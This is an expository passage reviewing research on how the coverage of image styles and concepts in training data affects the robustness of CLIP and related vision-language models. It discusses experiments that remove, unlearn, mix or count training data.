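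LAION-Natural also lacks the ambiguous images and most of the less clear-cut photographs, which a random sample would include. The mixtures control for this. LAION-Mix-16M draws its natural images from the same pool and has no ambiguous images, yet the model trained on it did best on renditions. The researchers also applied a natural-image filter to ImageNet, which contains few renditions, and trained ResNet-50 classifiers on the images that remained. These did about as well as classifiers trained on random ImageNet samples of similar size, so filtering alone did not visibly hurt performance.

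The researchers did not control for object classes, and they expect the mix of classes to differ between LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition. If people draw some objects more often than they photograph them, removing renditions would remove most examples of those objects. Losing many examples this way should also have lowered accuracy on photographs, because the photograph tests use the same ImageNet and DomainNet classes. Accuracy on photographs held steady, so class balance is unlikely to explain a drop of over 20 points, though it could account for a few of them. Kempf and colleagues cite research in which class distribution plays an important role, and they hold it constant in their own experiments.

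Caption style is harder to rule out because both studies selected images by appearance and left the captions alone. Captions of renditions probably contain words such as "drawing" or "clip art" more often than captions of photographs do, so a model trained on LAION-Natural is trained on fewer of those words as well as fewer renditions. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the renditions and rewriting their captions as if they described photographs. The problem is smaller in the pruning experiment, which removed at most 6% of the pairs.

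Both studies also relied on CLIP models to sort the images. The pruning study reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 between its similarity scores and those from a larger CLIP model, but two CLIP models could share a bias. If CLIP gives more weight to subject than to style, it will rate a photographed dog as fairly close to a sketched one. That would raise the cut-off in the pruning rule and leave more sketches in the data, which may partly explain why so many survived.

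### Making a trained model forget a domain

Retraining takes a lot of computation. The 28 CLIP models in the 2024 study took about 8,000 GPU-hours, even though they were small by industry standards. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call it computationally prohibitive to retrain a model like CLIP without particular domains. They instead used unlearning, further training intended to make a finished model lose some of what it learned.

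Their procedure pursued two goals at once:

1. To preserve general ability, they continued ordinary CLIP training on 595,000 image-text pairs from Conceptual Captions.
2. To erase DomainNet, they attached a small classifier that tried to tell DomainNet images from random noise using the image encoder's output. They trained the encoder to defeat this classifier, so that it would encode a DomainNet picture much like noise.

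They also ran the first step alone, which shows how much of the change comes from the extra training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | Original CLIP | Extra training only | With unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, sketches | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet, clipart | 64.3 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet, quick drawings | 12.1 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| DomainNet, photographs | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
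| ImageNet | 54.2 | 52.0 | 48.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 59.7 | 56.8 | 52.7 |
| Average of 33 other datasets | 51.1 | 49.7 | 45.5 |

Unlearning lowered CLIP's score by 11.7 points on DomainNet's sketches but only 0.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. If CLIP had lost the ability to recognise sketches, its score should have dropped sharply on both. It also fell by 7.4 points on DomainNet's photographs, which the procedure targeted along with the rest of DomainNet. The model seems to have become worse at DomainNet and somewhat worse in general, without losing the ability to recognise sketches. Training without renditions had nearly the opposite effect, greatly lowering the score on all kinds of rendition combined but not on photographs.

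Son and colleagues then fine-tuned the altered model on ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 48.8% to 69.8% and left ImageNet-R accuracy almost unchanged at 52.6%. MIRO, a method designed to preserve robustness, reached 74.1% on ImageNet but only 33.2% on ImageNet-R. The researchers interpret the low ImageNet-R score as a sign that such methods depend on what CLIP learned in pre-training. Their method, CLIP-DCA, reached 75.1% on ImageNet and 62.2% on ImageNet-R.

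CLIP-DCA also trains on 4,096 generated images in 512 styles, which restores some coverage of styles, but this does not seem to be the whole reason for its success. Adding the generated images and their descriptions without the method's main component, a loss that separates style from object class, raised the average over the 33 datasets only from 49.0% to 49.1%. The full method raised it to 52.1%.

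Kawamura, Goto and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, want models to forget domains so that, for instance, a self-driving car does not mistake a car painted on a billboard for a real one. They distinguish exact unlearning, which produces the same model as training without the data, from approximate unlearning, which tries to imitate that result with less computation. For deep networks, exact unlearning usually requires full retraining.

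Making CLIP forget one image domain is reportedly difficult mainly because it encodes painted and photographed cars in overlapping regions, so making it worse at one tends to make it worse at the other. On a reduced version of DomainNet, a simple method for forgetting one domain left accuracy on that domain at 51%. Adding a loss that pulls the domains apart, along with prompts adapted to each image, lowered it to 27%, but accuracy on the remaining domains also fell, from 85% to 78%. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) attempts the narrower task of making CLIP forget sketched cars while still recognising cars in other styles.

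These tests used the same object classes for unlearning and for evaluation. Udupa, Harandi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Vocabulary Domain Unlearning*, tested whether forgetting carries over to other objects by unlearning with only some of the classes and evaluating on all of them. Their method reduced accuracy on the forgotten DomainNet domain to 14.4% when it used every class, but only to 34.0% when it used a quarter of them. A simpler method left accuracy at 55.6% with a quarter of the classes. The method of Kawamura and colleagues kept accuracy on the forgotten domain low, at 14.6%, but accuracy on the domains it was supposed to preserve fell from 81.5% to 24.5%.

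If a model never trains on sketches, its behavior doesn't depend on which sketched objects someone chose for unlearning. It also avoids the loss of accuracy on photographs that unlearning can cause. When Udupa and colleagues made CLIP forget sketches, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.4% to 48.8%, even with their best method.

There is some evidence that making a model unlearn an object class can imitate leaving that class out of pre-training. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) wanted to know how well CLIP learns a new class from a few examples, which is hard to measure if the class was already in its pre-training data. They made CLIP forget the classes in seven datasets, then applied existing few-shot learning methods. The average accuracy of one method, CoOp, fell from 71.4% to 15.3%. To validate the approach, they trained small CLIP models from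 scratch on ImageNet with certain classes left out, and found similar trends in these models and the ones that had unlearned classes. An equivalent check for image domains would compare an unlearned CLIP model with one trained on LAION-Natural.

### Looking for unfamiliar test images

Another approach keeps the model fixed and changes the test. According to Son and colleagues, *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) separates test samples by whether the model learned them in pre-training. A sample that the model failed to learn may still have been in its training data, so this is different from measuring performance on an unseen domain.

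Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created *LAION-C*, a benchmark of images that the web is unlikely to contain. The older benchmark ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and similar damage to photographs, but LAION already contains many blurred and noisy pictures. LAION-C uses six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or breaking it into bent vertical lines. Li and colleagues measured how unfamiliar the images are with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the encodings of two image collections and is larger when they differ more. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

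Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on these images and compared them with 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best human observers. This counts against a strict version of the coverage explanation, in which models handle only the kinds of image they trained on.

The LAION-C result is compatible with the results from LAION-Natural. LAION-C is less like LAION than ImageNet-C is, but glitch art and photo mosaics exist online, so the training data may have included some similar images. The pictures under the distortions are also ImageNet photographs of common things such as dogs, boats and chairs, and many of the models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. A distortion hides parts of a photograph, while a line drawing has none of the original texture, so a model could be good at recognising a dog from the visible parts of a photograph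 and still fail on a sketch of one.

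## Experiments that add or mix image types

Removing images from a training set shows how much a model depends on them, while adding images can show which kinds give the model an ability and whether drawings in one style help it with drawings in another. The answers also matter to anyone choosing the sources and proportions of a training set.

### Six sources of image-text pairs

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on six sources of web data. They varied the number of image-text pairs and the length of training to get models with different accuracies from each source. For each source, they plotted accuracy on a shifted test set against accuracy on ImageNet and fitted a line. A higher line means greater effective robustness.

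| Source | Origin of the pairs | Pairs | Shifted tests on which it stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 million | None |
| LAION | Web pages in Common Crawl | 15.5 million | ImageNet-R |
| CC12M | Alt-text from web pages | 9.6 million | ImageNet-R |
| Shutterstock | A stock-image agency | 15.5 million | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 350 Reddit forums | 11.9 million | ObjectNet |
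| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 million | None |

No source was best on every test. On ImageNetV2, which has the same kind of photographs as ImageNet, all six lines coincided. Wikipedia's careful editing gave it no general advantage over sources with very little filtering.

This pattern fits the coverage explanation. Stock-image agencies sell a lot of clip art, and several captions in a random sample from Shutterstock describe vector illustrations or hand-drawn plants, which would explain why these data helped with sketches. RedCaps comes from forums where users mostly post photographs of things other than people. Many of these probably show household objects in ordinary rooms, as ObjectNet does. But Nguyen and colleagues did not count the drawings or household objects in each source, and the sources also differ in their captions.

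### Why more sources need not mean more robustness

Nguyen and colleagues found that a mixture of sources did not keep the full benefit of each one. They first combined 7.5 million pairs from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the line for the mixture fell between the lines for 15 million pairs from either source alone, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one to the other. A mixture of all six sources, with 2.7 million pairs from each, was less robust on every shifted test than the best single source for that test.

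With a fixed number of pairs, adding Flickr photographs can lower effective robustness on sketches because each one replaces a LAION image that might have been a drawing. But the line relating sketch accuracy to ImageNet accuracy hardly moved when the researchers used all 30 million pairs from both sources, which kept every LAION drawing. This is because effective robustness measures sketch accuracy relative to the level expected from ImageNet accuracy. The extra photographs improve ImageNet accuracy and so raise that expected level. A model can therefore get better at sketches and still lose effective robustness if it improves faster on photographs.

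The result is a reason to be careful about proportions, but it doesn't show that extra data makes a model worse at sketches. The comparison with the best single source is also demanding, because the best source changes from test to test. Someone who doesn't know which types of image a model will be used on may prefer a mixture that gives fairly good results on all of them.

Nguyen and colleagues also proved that dilution occurs in a much simpler setting, a linear classifier that separates two classes. Each dataset has a direction θ, which describes how its two classes differ on average, and a signal-to-noise ratio ρ, which is higher when the classes are easier to separate. With many examples and many features, accuracy on the shifted and standard tests falls on a straight line, once a conversion similar to the logit scale has been applied to both. The slope of the line is

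$$\text{slope}=\frac{\cos(\theta_{\text{shifted}},\theta_{\text{train}})\;\rho_{\text{shifted}}}{\cos(\theta_{\text{standard}},\theta_{\text{train}})\;\rho_{\text{standard}}}$$

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the shifted test is harder, a slope closer to 1 means a more robust model. The formula does not include the number of training examples or the training algorithm, which explains why small and large samples from one source give the same line.

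Suppose images have only two features, texture and outline, and both tests are equally noisy. The photograph test has direction (0.8, 0.6), and the sketch test has direction (0, 1) because only outlines matter there. A source of photographs with direction (0.8, 0.6) gives a slope of 0.60, and a source with more drawings, with direction (0.6, 0.8), gives 0.83. Mixing equal amounts of the two averages their directions to (0.7, 0.7) and gives a slope of 0.71. The second theorem proves that a mixture's slope always lies between those of its two sources.

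The third theorem concerns filtering data with a model that is already robust. If the filter is more likely to keep training examples that agree with that model, the average direction of the remaining data moves towards the model's own. A new classifier trained on the filtered data is then more robust than one trained on all the data, but no more robust than the original model. This might explain the success of LAION, whose makers used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-text pairs with a similarity below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, because they had not shown that unfiltered Common Crawl data produce less robust models than CLIP.

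The researchers also trained one model on YFCC and another on LAION, then averaged their outputs. The averaged predictions fell on the same line as those of a single model trained on both sources, and the same was true for six sources. Dataset builders can therefore use this method to predict the robustness of a mixture without training a model on it. The result also suggests that the joint model gained no extra robustness by combining what it had learned from the two sources. But both sources contain many ordinary objects in several styles, so there may have been little to gain from combining them.

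### Adding drawings while holding the rest constant

Kempf and colleagues tested whether models can combine styles and objects in this way. Their basic training set consisted of ImageNet-Captions (the Flickr photographs with their original text) and the photographs from DomainNet. They added images from DomainNet's other five domains: clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches.

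In each experiment, one domain served as the test. The test images showed 15 classes from different categories, such as lion, pizza and saxophone, but the model had to choose its answer from all 345 DomainNet classes. With sketches as the test domain, the four training sets were:

1. Photographs only.
2. Photographs plus clipart, infographics, paintings and quick drawings of every class, but no DomainNet sketches. This tests domain generalisation.
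3. Photographs plus sketches of the 330 other classes. This tests compositional generalisation with few domains.
4. Photographs, the four other domains, and sketches of the 330 other classes. This tests compositional generalisation with many domains.

The researchers used the same encoders and training procedure throughout. When they added a domain, they removed some of the added images to keep the total size comparable, while preserving the balance of classes and domains as far as possible. Only the photograph set was slightly smaller. DomainNet has no captions, so they used templates to generate captions such as "a sketch of a lion". Half the time, they replaced the name of the style with a neutral word such as "image" or "picture".

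The table gives accuracy on sketches of the 15 test classes. It also includes variants of the third and fourth sets, with different sketches.

| Sketches in the training data | With photographs only | With photographs and four other domains |
|---|---|---|
| None from DomainNet | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| The 330 other DomainNet classes | 19.2% | 28.1% |
| Classes that are not possible answers | 27.1% | 36.9% |
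| All DomainNet classes, including the 15 tested | 50.3% | 44.3% |

Adding the four other domains raised accuracy from 19.5% to 30.1%, although the training data contained no DomainNet sketches. Training on clipart and painted lions helped the model recognise sketched ones. Dataset size and class balance were nearly constant, so the variety of styles is the most likely cause.

With the four other domains present, the best result without DomainNet sketches of the tested classes was 36.9%, compared with 44.3% when the training data included them. The model therefore achieved about 70% of the possible improvement over the 19.5% baseline without those sketches. This is evidence against the narrowest version of the coverage explanation, in which a model must have trained on the same object in the same style. It supports a broader version, in which coverage of the style and coverage of the object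 can come from different images.

Added styles have to be related to the test images to help. When Kempf and colleagues added domains one at a time, clipart and paintings improved accuracy on sketches the most, while infographics and quick drawings had little effect or slightly lowered it. Sketches helped most when the test images were clipart. Accuracy on paintings did not improve, at 34.1% with photographs only and 33.8% with the other styles added. Many paintings are about as detailed as photographs, so the photographs may already have provided most of what transfers.

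The bottom row of the table shows the dilution that Nguyen's group described. Once sketches of the tested classes were in the training data, adding other domains lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 44.3%, because it left room for fewer sketches. The same happened in all five test domains. Adding domains helps when the training data lacks the kind of image being tested, but it can lower accuracy when the data already includes that kind.

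The researchers also measured how many sketches of the tested classes a model needs. They added between 5% and 100% of the available sketches while keeping the dataset the same size. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the number added, and models needed all of them to reach the highest score. Even with related styles in the training data, a handful of these sketches was therefore not enough to reach that score.

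### When partial coverage does not help

The most surprising result is in the second row of the table. Training on sketches of 330 classes did not help with sketches of the other 15, even though it should teach a model what sketches look like. The drops, from 19.5% to 19.2% and from 30.1% to 28.1%, are close to the variation between training runs.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was using a shortcut. Every DomainNet sketch in training belonged to one of the 330 classes, so the model could learn that all sketches belong to those classes. All 330 were also among the possible answers at test time, so such a model would tend to label a sketched lion as another animal that it had trained on as a sketch.

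To test this, they replaced the DomainNet sketches with ones from ImageNet-Sketch, using only classes with no counterpart in DomainNet. The model still trained on sketches, but none of the sketched classes was a possible answer. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9% with many domains and from 19.2% to 27.1% with few domains.

The replacement sketches came from a different collection and covered more classes, which may also have helped. A second experiment addresses most of this objection. The researchers trained on both kinds of sketch and gradually removed the DomainNet classes while keeping the ImageNet-Sketch ones. With two exceptions, accuracy rose at each step, so the competing answers seem to lower accuracy. In ordinary use such competition is unavoidable, because the people who build the training set don't know what answers a user will later offer the model.

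The next table compares accuracy on sketches, in per cent, for the four original training sets when one part of the experiment changes. The first row differs slightly from the averages above.

| Change to the experiment | Photographs only | Other domains, no sketches | Photographs and some sketches | Other domains and some sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.8 | 16.4 | 28.6 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-S-32) as image encoder | 5.9 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
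| Swin-T, another transformer, as image encoder | 11.3 | 15.2 | 10.4 | 14.0 |
| SigLIP loss, a variant of the contrastive loss | 19.7 | 26.1 | 16.4 | 27.5 |
| CC3M instead of ImageNet-Captions | 31.5 | 35.1 | 30.5 | 33.6 |
| CC12M instead of ImageNet-Captions | 48.3 | 51.2 | 41.7 | 51.7 |

Adding other domains to the training data improved accuracy on sketches in every row. Adding some sketches always lowered accuracy when there were no other domains, most of all with CC12M. When there were other domains, adding some sketches lowered accuracy in three rows and raised it slightly in the other three. On clipart, adding some clipart to the other domains raised accuracy in four of the six versions. These results therefore don't show that partial coverage is generally worse than none.

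CC12M is unusual because its "photographs only" model scored 48.3%, higher than the ImageNet-Captions model trained on other domains and sketches of every class. Kempf and colleagues point out that CC12M itself contains many sketches and clipart images, so it is not really a set of photographs. Its own drawings may weaken the shortcut when other domains are also present.

The researchers also suggest that compositional generalisation explains why CLIP lost so little accuracy in the 2023 pruning experiment, since the pruned data resembled their most successful training set. But many sketches of the tested classes probably remained after the pruning, so the model may not have needed to generalise this way.

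### Why quick drawings failed

Quick drawings are rough doodles with very few lines. When the training data included quick drawings of the 330 other classes along with all the other domains, the model recognised 50.7% of quick drawings from those 330 classes but only 1.7% from the 15 tested classes. With no quick drawings in the training data, accuracy on the tested classes was 4.8%. With quick drawings of every class, it rose above 50%. The model can therefore learn to recognise quick drawings of the tested classes, but what it learned about those classes from other styles did not carry over.

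Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions. Half of them contained a word such as "doodle", which might have led the model to encode quick drawings separately from other images. A new model trained on neutral captions encoded quick drawings closer to other images, but its accuracy on the tested classes fell to 0.7%.

They then examined the processing inside the image encoder. For each class and domain, they estimated how much the model's score for the right answer depended on each neuron, a single unit of the network. They kept the most important 10% in each layer and linked each of these to the three earlier neurons that influenced it most. The resulting diagram, or circuit, showed how the model recognises, for example, a lion in a sketch, and they could compare it with the circuit for a lion in clipart. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, quick drawings averaged 0.218 against the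 other domains, while the other domains averaged 0.268. Quick drawings also shared the fewest important neurons.

A related analysis compared models trained on more or fewer styles. It used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks an encoding into a limited number of features, to check which features mattered most for the same class in different domains. These features overlapped more when the training data included other drawing styles than when it had only photographs, by 7.1 percentage points for clipart and 4.1 points for sketches.

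These findings suggest that a model transfers to a new style when it processes that style with parts it already uses for other styles. But the gap in circuit similarity is modest, and the evidence is correlational. Quick drawings look unlike the other domains, which could cause both the separate processing and the low accuracy. A stronger test would change how much the circuits overlap without changing the images.

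### Labels instead of captions

Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures, using class labels. These classifiers also improved with more styles, and their accuracy on sketches rose from 15.0% with photographs only to 27.4% with the other domains added. The benefit of variety therefore doesn't depend on learning from captions.

The paper reports that CLIP was consistently a little more robust than the classifiers, possibly because its captions contain more information. However, when the test domain was missing from training, CLIP was more accurate on sketches (30.1% to 27.4%), but the classifiers were more accurate on the other four domains, including clipart (30.8% to 27.4%). CLIP's advantage was clearer when training included some classes from the test domain, with a score of 28.1% on sketches compared with the classifier's 22.2%.

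The shortcut may explain part of this difference. Adding sketches of the 330 other classes lowered the classifier's score by 5.2 points but CLIP's by only 2.0, and replacing them with sketches of classes outside the answer list raised the classifier's score to 30.1%. Richer text is a less obvious explanation, since the added drawings had only template captions and any extra information came from the Flickr text that accompanied the photographs.

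### Models that join an image encoder to a language model

Newer vision-language models use a small network called an adapter to connect an image encoder to a language model, usually after both have been trained. This raises the new question of whether the combined model still needs captioned pictures of zebras, for example, if the encoder has trained on images of zebras and the language model has trained on text about them.

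Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, found that it largely does. They chose ImageNet classes such as zebra, banana and pizza as their concepts, and used image encoders trained as ImageNet classifiers. They confirmed that the language model could answer questions about the concepts. Before training the combined models, they removed every image-text pair whose text named a held-out concept or whose image probably showed one, according to a CLIP model. This removed at most 9% of the data.

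| Combined model | Concept correctly named, without paired examples | With paired examples |
|---|---|---|
| Small captioner, 210 million parameters | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| Small model that picks the right text from 1,000 options | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much larger open model | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The large model still received some information about the objects. It described a zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe" and a pizza as a round pie with a crust. These descriptions resemble the output of the captioner that called a tuba a large metal instrument, except that here the language model had already learned the right word.

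Gideoni and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch in how image encoders and language models organise concepts. Two scenes can look alike but have very different descriptions, so an adapter that has learned to translate horses and giraffes can't place zebras correctly. More complex adapters did not help the small captioner, which stayed at 2.2% or below.

The larger model was not simply guessing from context, because it still reached 19.6% when the researchers limited it to a few words naming the main object. Its higher score may come partly from paired examples that slipped through the filter. In an early run, the filter missed about 20 pairs with the spelling "tooth brush", and the model then recognised toothbrushes much more often. A stricter filter roughly halved its accuracy on held-out concepts. Its accuracy without any paired examples may therefore be lower than 21.5%, but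 the toothbrush result also shows that a large model may need very few examples to recognise a concept.

LLaVA normally uses CLIP's image encoder, which has already learned from captioned images. The researchers replaced it so that CLIP's training couldn't supply the missing pairs. Their result shows that paired examples matter, but a standard LLaVA model wouldn't necessarily fail on every concept missing from its later training. The experiment also held out objects and tested them in photographs, so it doesn't show whether the combined model would cope with an unfamiliar style.

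In *Beyond Language Modeling* (March 2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues tested broader mixtures of text, video, image-text pairs and video labelled with actions. For each mixture, they trained a single network from scratch to produce both text and images. After fine-tuning on questions about images, the model trained on the broadest mixture had the highest average score over 16 benchmarks.

In a second comparison, one model trained on 100 billion tokens (small units of text or image) of question-answering data. Other models trained on 20 billion tokens of that data plus 80 billion tokens of video, image-text pairs or plain text, and all of them did better than the first. Even plain text helped, so better coverage of the test images can't fully explain the improvement. General language ability probably contributed.

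The choice of image-text pairs also mattered. Web images with new machine-written captions improved question answering, while stock images from Shutterstock improved image generation. The researchers combined the strengths of both kinds of source by training the model to describe images with ordinary web pairs and to generate them with Shutterstock pairs. The mixtures from Nguyen's group, by contrast, used every source for the same purpose and lost some of the best source's robustness.

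These results are only indirect evidence about image coverage. The main network was trained from scratch, but it received images through SigLIP 2, a frozen encoder already trained on captioned images. Models trained on every mixture therefore had access to whatever styles that encoder covered. Tong and colleagues also did not report separate scores for sketches, paintings or other domains.

### From small experiments to large models

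Nguyen and colleagues mostly used training sets of 15 million pairs or fewer, and Kempf and colleagues used sets of about half a million to 10 million. OpenAI used 400 million.

Nguyen's group argue that their findings should hold for larger models because effective robustness depends little on scale. CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same trend as OpenAI's, and earlier work found that models trained on even 1% of a dataset fall on the same trend line as models trained on all of it. This argument is good for styles that are common in a source but weaker for rare ones. If a collection has 5,000 woodcuts, a 1% sample has about 50, which may be too few for a model to learn anything from them.

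In the experiments on domains, adding other styles raised accuracy on sketches by 12.2 points with ImageNet-Captions, but by only 3.6 with CC3M and 2.9 with CC12M, which are larger. Kempf and colleagues say this is probably because DomainNet images make up a smaller share of the larger training sets, and because those sets already contain more variety. Variety may still matter at scale, but the 12-point gain does not show how much a new collection of drawings would add to a web-sized dataset. The results are also uncertain because they come from 15 test classes, and repeating the training does not show how much they would change with different objects.

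Template captions make the results easier to interpret but less realistic. Every added drawing had a caption naming its object, whereas a web drawing's caption may mention only the artist or the price. The experiments therefore show what extra styles can contribute when the text is reliable. Ordinary web drawings would probably contribute less per image.

The shortcut may also be weaker in web data. It appeared when 330 classes had sketches and 15 had none, but web collections are unlikely to have such a sharp divide for common objects. It could still affect objects that people often photograph but seldom draw. A large model might mistake a drawing of one of these for something people draw more often.

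A more realistic experiment would sort a web collection into sketches, paintings, clipart and other styles, then train on different combinations with the original captions. Kempf and colleagues suggest starting from LAION-Natural, the version of LAION without most of its drawings and paintings. They lacked the computing power to do this themselves, having already used about 25,000 GPU-hours on the small models.

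## Counting concepts in the training data of finished models

Experiments that add or remove images require training a new model for every change to the data, so most are limited to small training sets. Researchers can instead study existing models by counting how many training examples contain each of several thousand concepts, such as "tench" or "alley", then plotting a model's accuracy on each concept against the count. This is practical even for a corpus of 400 million image-text pairs, and it tests the coverage explanation on far more concepts than any retraining experiment has.

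The drawback is that researchers don't control how often each concept appears in the training data. Some concepts are common on the web and others are rare, for reasons that may also affect how easy they are to recognise, so accuracy could rise with frequency even if frequency were not the cause.

### How the counting works

The main study of this kind, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, covers ten CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models. Their training data came from CC3M, CC12M, YFCC-15M, LAION-400M and LAION-Aesthetics. The researchers took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets. For classification tests, the concepts are the class names, which include actions ("brushing teeth") and scenes ("abbey") as well as objects. For tests of image retrieval and generation, they are the nouns in the captions and prompts.

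The count for each concept took three steps:

1. Language software reduced the words in every caption to their dictionary forms and indexed them. A caption counted as a match for a concept of several words only if it contained all of those words.
2. An image-tagging model called RAM++ estimated the probability that each concept appeared in each picture, using a short description of the concept written by GPT-4. The researchers counted a picture if the probability was above 0.7. They chose this strict threshold to avoid false matches, at the price of missing some true ones.
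3. The final count included only the pairs in which both the caption and the picture matched.

The last step matters because captions often don't name what a picture shows. In 36% of the YFCC-15M pairs, the caption mentioned none of the concepts that the software found in the picture. The figure was 17% for CC3M and CC12M, and 5% for LAION-400M, which its makers had already filtered with CLIP. When the researchers checked 200 pairs from each corpus by hand, they got similar figures.

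In every corpus, a few concepts are very common and more than two-thirds occur at almost negligible rates. The same concepts tend to be common across corpora. Concept counts in any two of the four corpora used for CLIP correlate at 0.63 to 0.97, even though the corpora differ greatly in size and filtering.

### The log-linear relation

The researchers grouped the concepts by frequency and averaged each model's accuracy within the groups. The table shows these averages, in per cent, for CLIP models with the same image encoder (ViT-B-16), trained on four corpora.

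| Training corpus | No matching pairs | 1–10 pairs | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| CC12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| LAION-400M | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

Each column after the second has about ten times as many examples per concept as the one before it, and accuracy rises at every step. The relation is called log-linear because accuracy follows a roughly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the count:

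$$\text{accuracy}(n) = a + b\,\log_{10} n$$

n is the number of matching pairs, and b is the gain from having ten times as many. In the table, b averages between 6 points (LAION-400M) and 11 points (CC12M), but individual tenfold steps vary from 4 to 14 points. The line is therefore an approximation, and individual concepts fit it less closely than the group averages do.

Such a law makes progress difficult. Suppose a model recognises concepts that have 1,000 training examples 40% of the time, and b is 8 points.

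| Examples of the concept | Accuracy | Extra examples needed for the last 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | |
| 10,000 | 48% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 56% | 90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 64% | 900,000 |

Each gain of 8 points takes ten times as many additional examples as the one before. The word "exponential" in the paper's title refers to this growth. Gaining a single point takes a third more examples, which is about 330 more at the top of the table and about 330,000 more at the bottom. The line would reach 100% at about 32 billion examples of this one concept, several times the size of LAION-5B.

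The same pattern appeared with several text prompts, in image retrieval tests, and when the researchers counted concepts only in captions or only in pictures. It also held for CyCLIP and SLIP, two variants of CLIP with modified training objectives. The trend therefore doesn't seem to result from the model's design or the exact loss.

Frequency still leaves much of the difference in accuracy unexplained, as the columns of the table show. For concepts with 100 to 1,000 matching pairs, accuracy was 27.5% after training on CC3M and 61.3% after training on LAION-400M. Accuracy was even higher for concepts with fewer than ten pairs in LAION-400M (52.1%) than for concepts with thousands in CC3M (39.2%). The groups contain different concepts, but that probably strengthens the comparison, because a concept with fewer than ten matches among 400 million pairs is very rare. The other pairs in a large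 corpus must help, perhaps because a model that has learned many kinds of bird needs fewer examples of the next one. The LAION models may also have trained for longer.

The line therefore compares concepts within one corpus. It does not predict how well a model would handle a rare concept if the whole corpus grew, since the model would then also learn more about everything else.

### Zero counts and ambiguous names

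The column for concepts with no matching pairs seems to test true zero-shot recognition. For CC3M, scores are much lower on these concepts than on those with one to ten pairs. For LAION-400M, the difference disappears. The ViT-B-16 model scored 51.8% on concepts with no pairs and 52.1% on those with one to ten, and the other two LAION models did slightly better on concepts with no pairs. The paper still describes performance on concepts with no pairs as significantly lower, which is not true of its LAION results.

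A likely reason is that concepts with a count of zero are often still in the training data. One of the classes is "1993 Volvo 240 Sedan", and a caption that just says "my old Volvo" would not match it. The strict threshold for pictures misses more examples, and among 400 million pairs, quite a few could go uncounted. The researchers left zero counts out of their main plots because of this noise, and found that the overall trend held when they included them. But the zero column can't be used to measure how well CLIP recognises things it has never trained on.

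Counts can also be too high. For models trained on CC3M and CC12M, accuracy dips on some concepts with more than 10,000 pairs. The researchers found that many of these concepts have names with several meanings, such as "watch", "fly" and "bridge", so each count combines different things. Others are broad, such as "dog", which covers every breed, and accuracy on it depends heavily on which dogs the test includes.

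### Rare concepts may also be harder

The most important confounder is visual difficulty. Many of the rarest concepts are bird species, aircraft models and flowers. Telling a Cassin's finch from other finches would be hard even with plenty of examples, whereas a laptop is easy to tell from most other objects. Because the main plots pool 17 classification tests, they compare concepts that differ in visual difficulty as well as frequency.

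Inaccurate captions could produce the same pattern. People who photograph a rare bird may not know its name, so they may leave it out of the caption or use it for a different bird. Requiring a match in both image and caption reduces this problem, but RAM++, which has to recognise the bird in the image, may be least reliable for the same rare concepts.

The strong correlation between concept counts in different corpora makes these objections harder to dismiss. According to *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, a parallel study by Parashar and colleagues counted concepts only in the captions of LAION-2B, then used those counts to predict reasonably well the accuracy of models trained on other data. A count can therefore predict a model's accuracy even when it comes from data the model never used. This is expected if the corpora resemble each other, but a fixed property of each concept,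 such as its difficulty, would produce the same result.

The researchers tested two alternative explanations. The first was that models do well on common concepts merely because the corpus contains near-copies of the test images. To check this, they used Mayilvahanan and colleagues' 2023 pruning method to remove the 50 million LAION-200M images most similar to ImageNet's validation set. When they trained a model on the rest, accuracy still rose with concept frequency in the same way. Near-copies can't explain the whole trend, although the pruning targeted only one of the 17 classification tests.

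They also examined a model trained on SynthCI-30M, which contains 30 million computer-generated images with generated captions and a deliberately different mix of concepts. Accuracy again rose with concept frequency. If this set makes some normally rare concepts common, the result is evidence against difficulty as the explanation, because the finches would still be hard to tell apart. The paper does not report how closely the synthetic counts match those from the web, so the strength of this evidence is uncertain.

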